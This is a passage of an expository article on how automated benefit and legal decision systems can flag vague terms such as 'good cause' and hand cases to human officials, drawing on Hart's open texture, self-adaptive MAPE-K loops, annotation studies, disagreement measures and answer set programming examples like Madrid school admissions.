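# Automated decision systems that flag vague terms and hand cases to a human operator

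## Automated decisions, vague terms and self-adaptive systems

An automated decision system is software that applies rules or a trained model to decide a case, or to produce the result on which the decision rests. Tax offices, benefit agencies and banks use such systems because most of their cases are alike and many of their rules only compare one number or date with another. But some rules contain terms with unclear limits, such as "reasonable" or "good cause", which give the software nothing to measure. Australian commentators cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) hold that only prescriptive rules are easy to turn into code, and that a person must decide wherever a provision calls for judgement. One sentence of a statute can contain both kinds of provision, so an agency that wants to automate the prescriptive part needs software that can detect when judgement is required and hand the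 case to a person.

Philosophers of law have long studied why vague terms are hard to define. Software engineers have worked, mostly separately, on self-adaptive systems, which monitor themselves and change their own behaviour while they run. These systems sometimes have to choose between acting alone and calling an operator.

### A missed interview

Under a hypothetical benefit rule, a claimant who missed an interview keeps the benefit if they had good cause for missing it and their monthly income is under 1,000. One claimant's child was ill on the day of the interview, and the claimant's recorded income is 960.

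A programmer would write the rule as two conditions joined by "and". The income condition holds because 960 is less than 1,000. The other condition also needs a value of true or false, but the file doesn't contain one, so someone has to supply it. The programmer may have written a list of accepted reasons a year earlier that includes the claimant's own illness but omits a child's. Or a clerk may have ticked a box, or the program may treat an empty box as false. In each case the program gives a yes or no that looks the same as it would in a clear case, such as a claimant who was in intensive care that day or one who simply forgot. Neither an official who reads the result later nor a claimant deciding whether to appeal can tell that it rested on a judgement which a colleague might have made the other way.

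The vague term does not always affect the result. With an income of 1,400, the claimant would lose the benefit whatever counts as good cause. It is therefore more useful to record that a result depends on a vague term than that the rule contains one. A flag is a mark in the rule or its code that records this dependence.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and missing facts

A vague term has borderline cases, where competent readers who know the facts can still disagree on whether it applies. "Good cause" is vague. If the agency learned that the child had a moderate fever and that a neighbour the claimant hardly knew had offered to help, two experienced officials could disagree on whether the claimant had good cause.

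A term is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings. "Monthly income" could mean income before or after tax. If the claimant earns 1,080 before tax and 960 after it, the outcome depends on which meaning applies, but each meaning is precise, and the doubt disappears once someone with authority picks one. Doubt can also come from a missing fact, such as a week of casual work that never reached the file. In that case the wording is clear and the agency needs a payslip, but a payslip would not resolve doubt about what counts as "good cause".

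Degrees of truth and degrees of confidence are easy to confuse because both run from 0 to 1. A degree of truth is how far a vague statement holds when the facts are known. A degree of confidence is how strongly a person or system believes that a statement is true. An official might judge that a sick child is good cause to degree 0.7, with no fact in doubt. The same official might be 0.9 confident that the claimant's actual income is under 1,000, which is either true or false. Even specialists sometimes confuse the two. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Software Systems* (Esfahani and Malek, 2013) introduces fuzzy sets, which represent degrees of truth mathematically, using the example of a temperature that is partly cold and partly warm. It then explains a higher membership value as making it more likely that the element belongs to the set, which is a matter of confidence.

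### Hart's clear and doubtful cases

Discussions of vague legal terms usually start with *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961) by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle. Bicycles, airplanes and roller skates share some features of the plain case and lack others, so there are reasons both for and against applying the word, and no convention settles the matter. Whoever decides must ask whether the new case is enough like the plain one in relevant respects. The answer is in effect a choice, even if it is far from arbitrary. Hart called this feature of general language open texture. According to Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the phrase in a 1945 paper.

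In Hart's view, better drafting would reduce the doubt but could not remove it, because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their aim is unsettled for the cases they never imagined. Those who banned vehicles from the park decided that quiet was worth the exclusion of cars and buses, but they never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Rules of interpretation cannot remove the doubt either, since they too use general words that need interpreting. A lawmaker can still force certainty by declaring a few features of the plain case necessary and sufficient for all time. Hart objects that this settles future questions in advance "but also in the dark". A programmer who writes a closed list of good causes also settles future questions this way, usually with less authority than a lawmaker.

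"Good cause" is harder to apply than "vehicle". Hart observed that where cases vary too much for a specific rule, lawmakers set a broad standard, such as a "fair rate" or "reasonable care", and leave an agency or a court to decide what it requires. Some cases are still clear. An extortionate rate is unfair, and so is one too low to give anyone a reason to run the service. But most real disputes fall between these extremes, whereas a rule about vehicles is unclear only in marginal cases. An agency that automates a "good cause" rule should therefore expect to need human judgement fairly often.

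Hart used "open texture" for a property that general words have whether or not anyone wants it. Later authors also apply the term to deliberate vagueness. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies it to "reasonable", "good faith" and "material", which are vague on purpose, and *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) uses "open-textured" for terms that legislators choose in order to delegate discretion to courts. A drafter may welcome someone resolving an accidental doubt, such as whether roller skates count as vehicles, but software that settles a question the legislature deliberately left open takes over a power that was meant for someone else.

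The American legal theorist Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, insisted that the language of a rule could never by itself determine a legal outcome. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) reconstructs the exchange. *Garner v Burr* (1951), a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, gives Fuller some support. A farmer put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it along a road, although the law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. Magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle, but the appeal court reversed their decision, largely because Parliament had wanted to protect road surfaces. Few people would put "vehicle", an ordinary descriptive word, on a list of vague terms, so a system that relied on such a list would have missed the problem.

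Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, argued that abstract expressions of this kind are not vague. In his view, they require the judge to construct a theory of what the standard demands, and there is virtually always a right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that no plausible theory of careless driving will distinguish a tyre from the same tyre with one molecule less rubber, so borderline cases remain. This dispute matters less for software design than Fuller's point does. Even if there is a right answer about the sick child, competent officials will disagree about what it is, and the program has no better way than they do of finding out.

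### The managed part, the managing part and the loop between them

A self-adaptive system is software with a feedback loop that monitors it and changes its behaviour while it runs. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) follows the software engineer Danny Weyns in dividing such a system into two parts. The managed system does the work users want, and the managing system contains the feedback loop and manages the quality of that work. In a building with battery-powered sensors, for instance, the managed system collects data on who is present and which doors are locked, while the managing system adjusts the network settings to save energy.

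The standard design for the managing system is the MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan, execute, knowledge), which came out of IBM's work on computers that manage themselves. In IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2004), the monitor collects details from the system and organises them into situations that need analysis, and the analyser determines whether anything has to change. The planner then works out how to make the best available change, and the executor carries out the plan. All four components share a store of knowledge, typically models of the system that the loop keeps up to date.

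In the benefit agency, the managed system is the program that applies the rule. The monitor collects the recorded income of 960, the note about the child and the flag on "good cause". The analyser determines that the income condition holds, so the result depends only on the flagged term. The planner compares issuing a decision anyway, writing to the claimant for more detail and passing the case to an official. The execution component then sends the letter or puts the case in the official's queue. The knowledge store holds the rule, past decisions and whatever the agency has learned about how its officials work. Passing the case to the official is a hand-over, which is the transfer of a single case or action from software to a human operator at run time.

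*Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) describes a European robotics project whose loop, MAPLE-K, has an extra phase named "Legitimate". This phase verifies a proposed change against safety requirements before the robot applies it. A public agency could use a similar phase to check that the law permits software to take a planned action.

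A human in the loop carries out part of the decision process, as when an official answers every "good cause" question, while a human on the loop watches the system and steps in only when needed. Esfahani and Malek use "human in the loop" differently, to mean that the software depends on the conduct of its users, such as the rescue crew that works alongside their example robot.

The planner usually ranks its options by utility, a number that scores each outcome. Esfahani and Malek show how much uncertainty a single score can leave out, using a robot with 16 possible configurations where the aim is to keep both battery use and response time low. One configuration scores highest when the estimates are treated as exact, but when they are replaced with ranges that reflect the uncertainty, the scores overlap and no configuration is plainly best. Esfahani and Malek propose to redefine the best option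 as one that does well on three counts: a high most-likely utility, a good chance of turning out better than that, and a small chance of turning out worse. This option may have a lower expected score than the conventional choice, but the system avoids options that look excellent only because the calculation ignored uncertainty. A yes-or-no benefit decision ignores uncertainty in much the same way.

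### What engineers mean by uncertainty

Engineers of self-adaptive systems have drawn up many lists of sources of uncertainty. Ramirez, Jensen and Cheng (2012), in *A Taxonomy of Uncertainty for Dynamically Adaptive Systems*, name 26 and sort them by whether they arise when people state the requirements, when they design the system, or when it runs. Esfahani and Malek list nine and classify each by whether it comes from variability, as sensor noise does, or from lack of knowledge, as doubt about users' objectives does. They argue that probability distributions suit variability but often cannot express a user's doubt about what he or she wants.

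Later work added dimensions for classifying uncertainty more than it added sources of uncertainty. A 2017 review that Mahdavi Hezavehi summarises classifies each uncertainty by its location, nature, level, emerging time and source. Sartaj and colleagues use twelve dimensions, including risk, duration and ethical implications, which they developed from a survey of practitioners who work with four robots. None of the twelve covers whether a goal is clearly worded. *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues, reports on a 2023 seminar of 30 researchers. It groups the known sources under the system itself, its goals, its context and the humans around it. Weyns and colleagues also acknowledge that the field still lacks a comprehensive understanding of what uncertainty is, and that most research has dealt with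 unknown numbers such as failure rates.

Vague rules fit these schemes badly. Ramirez and colleagues define uncertainty as incomplete or inconsistent knowledge that means a system cannot tell which of two or more alternative states is true. This definition fits the missing payslip well, but it fits "good cause" only if there is a hidden true state to find, which some philosophers believe and Hart did not. The seminar report has a broader definition, under which an actor is uncertain about something when the actor believes it can have more than one value.

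The 2012 taxonomy's vocabulary can also mislead, because it uses "ambiguity" to mean a lack of numerical precision or accuracy, as with a thermometer that cannot distinguish 37.0 degrees from 37.9. The entry closest to "good cause" is "ambiguous requirement", a specification that people can interpret in different ways. Ramirez and colleagues recommend refining such requirements before design begins, though they admit that this is not always possible. This is sound advice for a car's cruise control, but refining a statute in this way can fix its meaning prematurely, which Hart warned against.

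Weyns and colleagues come closer to the legal problem with the example of a smart home that is meant to keep rooms "warm". Their solution starts with a provisional meaning of "warm" for each room and revises it as the system gathers information about the home and its occupants. This works because the occupants have the authority to decide what counts as warm for them, whereas neither a claimant nor the agency's programmer has the authority to decide what counts as "good cause".

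For decisions like the one about the missed interview, the sources of uncertainty described in the literature can be grouped into doubts about the facts, the meaning of the rule, and the behaviour of the people involved.

| Where the doubt lies | Published categories | In the good-cause case | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | Sensor noise, inaccuracy, incomplete information (Ramirez and colleagues); noise, context (Esfahani and Malek) | The recorded 960 may omit casual earnings | A payslip or bank statement |
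| The meaning of the rule | Ambiguous requirement (Ramirez and colleagues); objectives (Esfahani and Malek) | A child's illness may or may not be good cause | A judgement by someone entitled to make it |
| The behaviour of people | Human in the loop (Esfahani and Malek); human aspects (Weyns and colleagues) | The official may be overloaded or overlook the note; the claimant may not answer a letter | Records of how officials and claimants have acted before |

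The sorting does not cover the system itself. That is acceptable for a short rule in ordinary code, which returns the same output for the same input, but much less acceptable when a language model processes the claimant's explanation. *Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems* (Vaidhyanathan, Villegas and colleagues, 2026) lists the uncertainties that such models introduce, including outputs that vary for identical input and plausible but false statements.

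They also stress that uncertainties interact. One may dominate, amplify or counteract another, or the two may be independent. In the benefit case, a thin file amplifies the doubt about what "good cause" means, because an official who does not know how ill the child was has to apply the term to a range of possible situations, some clear and some borderline. A phone call to the claimant might show that the case is clear, or confirm that it is squarely borderline.

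## Finding and marking the vague terms in a rule

The benefit agency's software can react to "good cause" only if someone has marked the term before the first case arrives. That person has to find the places in the rule where competent people could disagree, and record enough about each for a programmer or an official to act on it. Researchers have tried this with students, word lists and language models. Most of the difficulty arises because people who read the same text tend to mark different terms.

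### Six types of ambiguity in a health-records regulation

Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, asked whether people who build or assess software can find the unclear places in a law. They used a section of a US regulation that lists what an electronic health-record system must do to be certified. They called any text without a single clear interpretation ambiguous, so their six types of ambiguity included vagueness.

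| Type | What makes the text unclear | Example from the regulation | Average found per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word or phrase has several valid meanings | A medication history "for longitudinal care" may be complete or abridged for one purpose | 2.6 |
| Syntactic | The grammar allows several readings | In "electronically record, modify, and retrieve", the adverb may govern one verb or all three | 3.1 |
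| Semantic | The sentence has several interpretations in its context | Software must "compare" medication lists, perhaps by cost, length or drug interactions | 1.6 |
| Vagueness | The statement has borderline cases or depends on a point of comparison | It is unclear what counts as linking a test result to a patient record | 9.8 |
| Incompleteness | The sentence gives too little detail | "Certain users" may adjust notifications, but the text omits which users | 9.0 |
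| Referential | The reader cannot tell what a phrase refers to | The text mentions objectives with a "percentage-based measure" without naming them | 6.6 |

Eighteen students from a graduate course on privacy took part, and the researchers dropped one who had completed only five of the 23 paragraphs. Nine of the remaining 17 described themselves as technologists. The paper groups the other eight, seven business analysts and one legal analyst, as policy analysts. After a tutorial in the previous class, the students had 50 minutes for 104 lines of text. They noted the type and line of each ambiguity, circled those they thought intentional, and judged whether engineers should be able to build software that complies with each paragraph.

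The participants found an average of 33.47 ambiguities each, or about one every three lines. They placed 97.5% of these in the six types and the rest under "other". That coverage is less impressive than it seems, because the types overlap and the participants had just learned them.

Agreement was weak. The intraclass correlation for the number of ambiguities of each type was 0.316, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Fleiss' kappa for the simpler question of whether a paragraph was unambiguous was 0.0446, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. All 17 thought the paragraph on laboratory results was ambiguous, and 16 thought the opening paragraph was, but they hardly agreed on the other 21.

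Professional habit explains some of this. Technologists found 1.8 times as many incomplete statements as policy analysts did, while policy analysts found 4.4 times as many lexical ambiguities. Effort also varied. One participant recorded 55 ambiguities in the first eleven paragraphs and none in the last twelve. Some participants were also more inventive. The regulation requires a system to end a session after a "predetermined time of inactivity", and one participant noticed that "time" could mean a time of day, in which case the software would log everyone off at closing time. The researchers had missed this reading despite studying the section many times. It would help an agency to have both programmers and policy staff read its rules.

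Massey and colleagues do not grade the answers against an expert key because they consider ambiguity subjective and count a statement as ambiguous if a reader finds it so. Taken literally, this would make every flag correct and make it impossible for a reader to miss an ambiguity. Earlier research on software requirements offers a more usable standard, under which an ambiguity is harmless if only one of the readings is reasonable, as with the closing-time reading, and harmful if several are. Massey and colleagues set this distinction aside in their 2014 study because applying it takes legal knowledge that the participants might not have had.

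Even readers who notice an ambiguity may not act on it. In 216 judgements, participants said that engineers should be able to build compliant software, yet in 104 of these they also saw an ambiguity in the paragraph that they considered unintentional. A flag that is only a comment in the code is therefore unlikely to stop a programmer who thinks the meaning is clear enough.

### Vague terms in four European laws

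*The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton et al., 2024) uses "open texture" to cover vagueness, ambiguity, under-specification and contested concepts. It compares a term to a lever that tips between settled and open under three kinds of force. Internal forces come from the word itself. External forces come from people and institutions. For example, a litigant with money and time can reopen an accepted meaning, and an authority can narrow it again by issuing guidelines. Lateral forces shift the lever's pivot, so a challenge moves the lever further when it has merit and concerns a matter that society cares about. One example in the paper is a Swiss ruling that a driver who unbuckles a seat belt at a red light does so "while driving".

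The model includes no way to measure the external and lateral forces, and the researchers tested only the internal ones. But the model implies that flags go out of date. A tribunal might settle whether a child's illness counts as good cause, and a lawsuit might raise doubts about a word that nobody had thought to flag.

The test involved 26 participants. In its main part, 20 law students worked in ten pairs, and each pair read about 5,000 words from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its directive on data protection in law enforcement, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. A student marked a word if the answer to at least one of four questions was yes:

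- Is there more than one quantity associated with it? (A "month" has 28 to 31 days.)
- Does it cover a broad spectrum of meanings, as "appropriate behaviours" does?
- Is there no agreement on a single definition, as with "terrorism"?
- Does it express or presuppose a value, as "liberty" does?

Students working alone agreed poorly, with an average Cohen's kappa (a version of kappa for two raters) of 0.24. In a second round, each student saw the words that only their partner had marked and chose which to add. Kappa rose to 0.70, and Guitton and colleagues conclude that legal scholars can agree on which words are open-textured. Some of that rise is due to the procedure, because students could add their partner's words but were not asked to withdraw their own. To guard against careless acceptance, the researchers checked that students used the four questions in similar proportions in both rounds.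 But a student who accepted every suggestion and then picked a plausible question would have passed this check.

The students also scored from 1 to 5 how open each word was. On words both had marked, their scores differed by 1.1 on average in the first round and 1.26 in the second. The researchers consider this difference small, but two people who picked scores at random would differ by only 1.6 on average.

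*Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) used a stricter second round on a different task. After more than ten rounds of training, eight law students labelled features such as references, obligations and exceptions in 200 EU provisions. Before the second round, they learned where they had disagreed, but not what the others had written. Agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.79 on exceptions and from 0.69 to 0.73 on obligations, but fell from 0.59 to 0.57 on the consequences in if-then statements. Agreement on references to other laws, which are easy to recognise, was already 0.91 in the first round. A second round like this one would probably also have raised agreement on vague terms, but by less than in the Maastricht test.

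Another of Guitton and colleagues' results is more encouraging for a small agency, because a few careful readers may be enough to find the affected clauses. Before the main test, four people, two of whom co-wrote the study, compiled a list of 198 terms. Searching the four laws for these terms marked 59.9% of clauses, compared with 65.9% for the twenty students' list, and the two searches mostly marked the same clauses (kappa 0.747). These clauses may not all deserve a flag, though, since the students' list includes "any", "during" and "ability".

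### Searching with patterns and language models

Once a list of vague terms exists, a program can easily search for them. *Law Smells* (Coupette, Hartung and colleagues, 2021) uses pattern matching to find problems in the United States Code, including ambiguous uses of "and", "or" and commas. The paper borrows the term "smell" from programming, where it means a surface sign that usually points to a deeper problem but may be harmless. It also distinguishes problems visible in the text from those that appear only when people use the law. "Vehicle" in the chicken-coop case is a problem of the second kind, so officials need a way to add flags after a rule is in use.

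Language models can look for vague terms without a fixed list. Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, gave the GDPR to two models, gpt-3.5-turbo and llama-2-70b-chat, and asked 12 annotators to assess the output. The first scored 0.84 and the second 0.67 on F1, which combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of vague terms it finds. The researchers also tried four other models with six prompts. They suggest that gpt-3.5-turbo could complement human annotators or even replace them.

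Both of the main models are now several generations old, so newer software can probably score higher than 0.84. A more lasting problem is that the score treats both kinds of error alike. A model that missed 28% of the vague terms but made no false flags would score 0.84, and so would one that found every term but was wrong in 28% of its flags, although the two would be very different tools for an agency. The annotators also agreed little with one another, as in the earlier study, so the score depends partly on who they were.

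*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) describes a similar search of Greek legislation using the model Llama 3.3. The model's findings on vague terms and on powers delegated to the executive overlapped by more than 70% with those of simple pattern matching. The model also reported circular references and contradictory clauses, which pattern matching rarely catches. The overlap helps check consistency, but it can't reveal terms that both methods missed.

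### Missed flags and excessive flags

Missing a vague term leads to false certainty, as in the case of the missed interview, while marking too many makes officials spend time on cases that never needed them. The Maastricht data suggest how quickly overmarking can grow. When the list included only words that both students in a pair had marked independently, it had 106 words, and 48% of GDPR clauses contained at least one of them. When it included any word that at least one student had marked, it had 761 words, and 74.8% of clauses contained at least one.

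Most decisions rest on more than one clause. If 60% of clauses carried a flag and the flags fell at random, only about 6% of decisions that rest on three clauses would have no flags. An agency that sent every flagged case to a person would then automate very few of these decisions.

Missed flags are still the worse error, because nobody can see them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) makes this point about researchers who force unclear texts into a category, for instance by coding them all as zero, which can raise agreement while making the results less valid. A benefit program does the same when it treats an empty "good cause" box as false. The paper recommends reporting a range instead. For example, if 600 of 1,000 claims clearly succeed, 100 clearly fail and 300 depend on "good cause", the success rate lies between 60% and 90%. Unnecessary flags widen this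 range, while missed flags narrow it and may leave the true rate outside it.

Language models appear to lean towards the worse error, which is treating an open legal conclusion as established. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested whether models can tell if a legal conclusion follows from a text, and this was their most common mistake. They made it by adding assumptions that the text does not contain. Formal solvers, which derive only what explicit rules entail, tended to leave too much open. An agency could run both and have a person read the passages where the results differ.

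All this favours flagging terms generously, provided that the system sends a case to an official only when the result depends on a flagged term. A flag then adds no work for officials in cases that other conditions decide.

### Disagreement as a signal

Disagreement between readers can be what the agency wants to measure, not only a defect in the method. *Vagueness, Open texture and Computational dialectics* (St-Vincent, Poulin and Bratley, 1994) treats vagueness as the result of differing opinions about a concept's definition.

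Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn this idea into a score. Instead of asking people whether a text is vague, they describe concrete cases and ask whether the rule permits each one and whether it prohibits it. A rater's two answers combine into one number: 1 if the rule permits the case, 0 if it prohibits it, and 0.5 if the rater thinks it does neither. If m is the average of these numbers over all raters, the disagreement on the case is

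d = 4 × m × (1 − m).

For each case, d is 0 when all raters give the same definite answer and 1 when they split evenly. Half of d is the probability that two raters picked at random reach conflicting verdicts. The rule's score is the average of d over the cases.

Suppose ten officials consider whether various claimants had good cause. All ten accept the claimant who was in intensive care, so the score d is 0. If eight accept the claimant whose child had a fever and two do not, d is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64, and there is a 32% chance that two randomly chosen officials would disagree about the case. If all ten say that the rule does not settle the matter, d is 1 even though nobody disagrees. Dong and colleagues therefore split the score into each rater's own indecision and the differences between raters. The distinction matters in practice. They cite Chen and Zhang (2023), who found that more context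 reduces an individual's uncertainty, while discussion reduces disagreement between people.

The students in the flagging studies disagreed about whether a term was vague, which is different from disagreeing about how it applies. Two officials might argue over whether "month" is vague and still calculate every deadline identically. Officials might all leave "vehicle" unmarked, but magistrates and an appeal court may disagree about whether a chicken coop is one. An agency learns more from disagreement about cases, because the danger for a claimant is that another official would have decided differently. It should therefore give its officials sample cases to decide as well as asking them to mark vague words.

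Recruiting raters is expensive, so Dong and colleagues tested whether language models can simulate them. They wrote 20 university policies on speech and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty US adults, split equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged each policy. The simulated raters' scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human scores, a moderate result from a single subject area. Asking a model to rate a policy's ambiguity directly worked much worse. On a second set of policies, written so that how clear a policy sounds would not match how much people disagree about it, these direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order. The researchers designed that set to expose the weakness, so the result does not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary rules. Simulated raters might help an agency choose which clauses its officials should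 examine first, but a correlation of 0.48 is too low for them to replace the officials.

Some evidence also suggests that measures of unclear wording can predict real disputes. Dong and colleagues cite Hall and Paschal (2026), who had language models score prediction-market contracts for clarity. If one contract later led to a dispute and another did not, the scores would rate the disputed one as less clear about three times in four. But the scores came from a checklist written for such contracts, not from disagreement over cases, and nobody has shown that similar scores predict disputes over statutes.

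Some disagreement between annotators comes from fatigue or misread instructions rather than from vague terms, so the study of EU provisions had a researcher correct such mistakes after the annotators had revised their own work. Agreement can also mislead, since ten officials from one office may share a habit that a court would reject. Dong and colleagues recommend drawing a diverse group of raters from the people a policy affects, which for a benefit rule would include claimants' advisers as well as officials. Disagreement between language models is cheaper to collect, but *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* describes it as an imperfect proxy for ambiguity.

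### What a flag should record

The Maastricht students filled in a row for each word, giving its score, the questions that prompted the mark, the law and article, and an optional note. Coupette and colleagues propose a profile for each type of problem that covers what it is, why it matters, and how to detect and fix it, with an example. Neither format records who may settle a word's meaning, which a public agency needs to know before it changes anything.

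Massey and colleagues suggest that engineers may be able to resolve an intentional ambiguity by pointing to an outside standard, such as a government or industry standard for "reasonable security practices", and that all other ambiguities should go to a legal expert. This rule depends on recognising which ambiguities are intentional. Participants agreed even less about that than about ambiguity in general, although 13 of the 17 did see that the regulation leaves "emergency" open on purpose. The rule also gives the expert too much power over a term like "good cause", because a lawyer can advise on what a tribunal would probably decide but cannot make the decision for it.

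Past rulings help most when the record includes the reasons. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to extract from each judgment why the judge found that a vague concept, such as "dwelling", did or did not fit the facts. An official can compare those facts with a new case, which a list of outcomes alone would not allow. The record will always have gaps for broad standards. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* notes that reference material does not exist for every context and that these standards do not break down into well-defined factors. An empty entry therefore means the point is still open, not that the term is clear.

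For the benefit rule, a complete flag might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Term and place | "Good cause", in the condition on missed interviews |
| Type | Vague and value-laden, with one general meaning |
| Intention | Deliberate; the legislature left the judgement to those who decide cases |
| Who may settle it | The responsible official in a single case; a tribunal on appeal |
| Past rulings | Facts, outcome and reasons for each; none yet on a child's illness |
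| Disagreement | 0 for intensive care and 0.64 for a child's fever, from ten officials |
| Next review | After any relevant ruling or new guideline, and at least once a year |

The review date matters even if the statute never changes. One new ruling on sick children would change the entries for past rulings and probably those for disagreement, and officials who had read it would judge the sample cases differently.

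## Running a rule while a vague term stays open

Once the benefit agency has flagged "good cause", its program still needs instructions for cases that depend on the term. Programmers have often avoided the problem. The team that turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program in 1986 bypassed concepts such as "without undue delay", according to a later talk by team member Robert Kowalski, cited in *Automated Legal Reasoning with Discretion to Act Using s(LAW)* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues, 2023). *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a programming language for tax and benefit law, but one intended for provisions that generally leave no room for human judgement. L4, another language for legal rules, passes the question to a person. *How L4 Approaches Law*, part of the L4 documentation, gives the example of "reasonable efforts", where the decision tree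 sooner or later "needs to call an external decider for input".

Stopping at every flagged term would waste officials' time on claimants such as the one who earns 1,400, whom the agency must refuse whatever good cause means. The L4 documentation also mentions ternary logic, in which a condition can be true, false or unknown. That is enough for this claimant, since "unknown and false" is false. But it fails on a slightly longer rule, under which a claimant with good cause keeps the benefit and a claimant without it keeps the benefit but receives a warning. Every claimant keeps the benefit under this rule, but ternary logic can't establish that, because "has good cause" and "lacks good cause" are both unknown, and "unknown or unknown" is unknown. Its result doesn't depend on whether the two conditions are opposites.

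Researchers have developed two richer techniques. One runs the rule under several readings of the vague term and compares the results. The other gives the term a degree of truth.

### Answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) is a kind of logic programming in which one program can have several solutions, called answer sets or stable models. A program consists of facts, such as "the child was ill", and rules of the form "A holds if B holds and C does not hold". "C does not hold" means only that the program cannot derive C. This suits legal rules with exceptions, because such a rule applies unless the program can derive an exception to it.

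A set of statements is an answer set if it passes this check:

1. Assume that the statements in the set are true and all others are false.
2. Delete every rule that requires the absence of a statement in the set.
3. Remove the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, since the assumption satisfies them.
4. Derive everything that follows. The set passes if the result is the same set.

Two rules that block each other show how a question can stay open. The symbol ":-" means "if".

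```
good_cause    :- not no_good_cause.
no_good_cause :- not good_cause.
```

The set that contains only `good_cause` passes. Step 2 deletes the second rule because it requires the absence of `good_cause`. Step 3 removes the first rule's condition, which leaves a plain fact from which `good_cause` follows. The set that contains only `no_good_cause` passes in the same way. The empty set fails because both rules remain and yield both statements. The set with both statements fails because step 2 deletes both rules and nothing follows. The program therefore has exactly two answer sets, one for each answer to the open question.

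Programmers can also write a choice rule, which specifies how many of several options hold. If at least one and at most two of p and q must hold, there are three answer sets: p alone, q alone, and both. A denial removes every answer set that contains a given combination. A program whose rules contradict one another may have no answer set.

### School places in Madrid

Arias and colleagues built a legal reasoner called s(LAW) and used it to model how publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region award places. In their model, a student must meet one common requirement, such as belonging to a large family, and one specific requirement, such as having a sibling at the school or living nearby. An exception applies to students who want bilingual classes but lack an English certificate.

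Force majeure is one of two matters the rules leave open. "Nearby" means in the same educational district except in cases of force majeure, which the rules do not define in advance. The EU Court of Justice describes force majeure as abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances outside a party's control, whose consequences could not have been avoided even with all due care. Arias and colleagues call this ambiguity, but the term is vague. They code it as two rules that block each other, so the program has one answer set with force majeure and one without.

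A school may also add a criterion of its own, and the program leaves this open too. It first checks that the criterion serves a purpose such as diversity and does not discriminate by sex, race or religion, as the law requires. If the criterion is lawful, another blocking pair produces one answer set in which the school applies it and one in which it does not, and the school chooses between them. According to Arias and colleagues, most Spanish legal scholars reject full automation where an authority exercises discretion.

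A judge can review whether an authority correctly applied a vague term such as "force majeure" or "good cause", but cannot replace a school's choice between lawful options. Since the code uses the same pattern for both, the flag has to record whether the open question is about applying a term or choosing between options.

The team tried the program on six invented students. The last column shows who or what could resolve the doubt.

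| Student | Answer from s(LAW) | What decides the case | Same in every answer set? | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Place | Meets all requirements | Yes | |
| 2 | No place | Lacks the English certificate | Yes | |
| 3 | Place | Force majeure | No | An official's judgement |
| 4 | Place | Missing proof of a social benefit and of English | No | The documents |
| 5 | Place | The school's criterion for foreign students | No | The school's decision |
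| 6 | No place | The school's criterion for an ethnic group is unlawful | Yes | |

Anyone who saw only the answers would think that four students had a place, but only student 1's is secure. The program returns "yes" as soon as one answer set supports it. Its written explanation for student 3 includes the line that force majeure "is assumed" to hold, and when the researchers excluded that assumption, student 3 lost the place. They point out that students 3 and 4 would lose their places under other assumptions. The same is true of student 5, because the school might not apply its criterion. An agency that used such a program would therefore have to ask both whether a claimant can succeed and whether the claimant can fail. Arias and colleagues similarly suggest collecting the answer sets and examining what holds in all of them and what holds only in some.

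The evaluation shows little more than that the method can represent a real regulation. Arias and colleagues ran the six cases on a laptop and reported no trial with officials or real applications. School admissions are also easier than "good cause", because nobody can list every reason for missing an interview. They classify admissions as a task where all the relevant issues are known in advance, which is one criterion in a published scheme for sorting legal tasks. They also recommend ASP for tasks where the issues are not all known, but did not test it on one.

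### Robbery and snatch theft in Italy

A yes-or-no pair is a crude way to represent a term with several plausible limits. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) instead give a vague concept a range of values. They model parts of the Italian Criminal Code, including the line between snatch theft, where the thief uses force only on the object, and robbery, where the thief uses force on the person. One decisive question is how closely the object adhered to the victim's body. They see no objective way to describe this, so a choice rule produces one answer set for each level of adherence.

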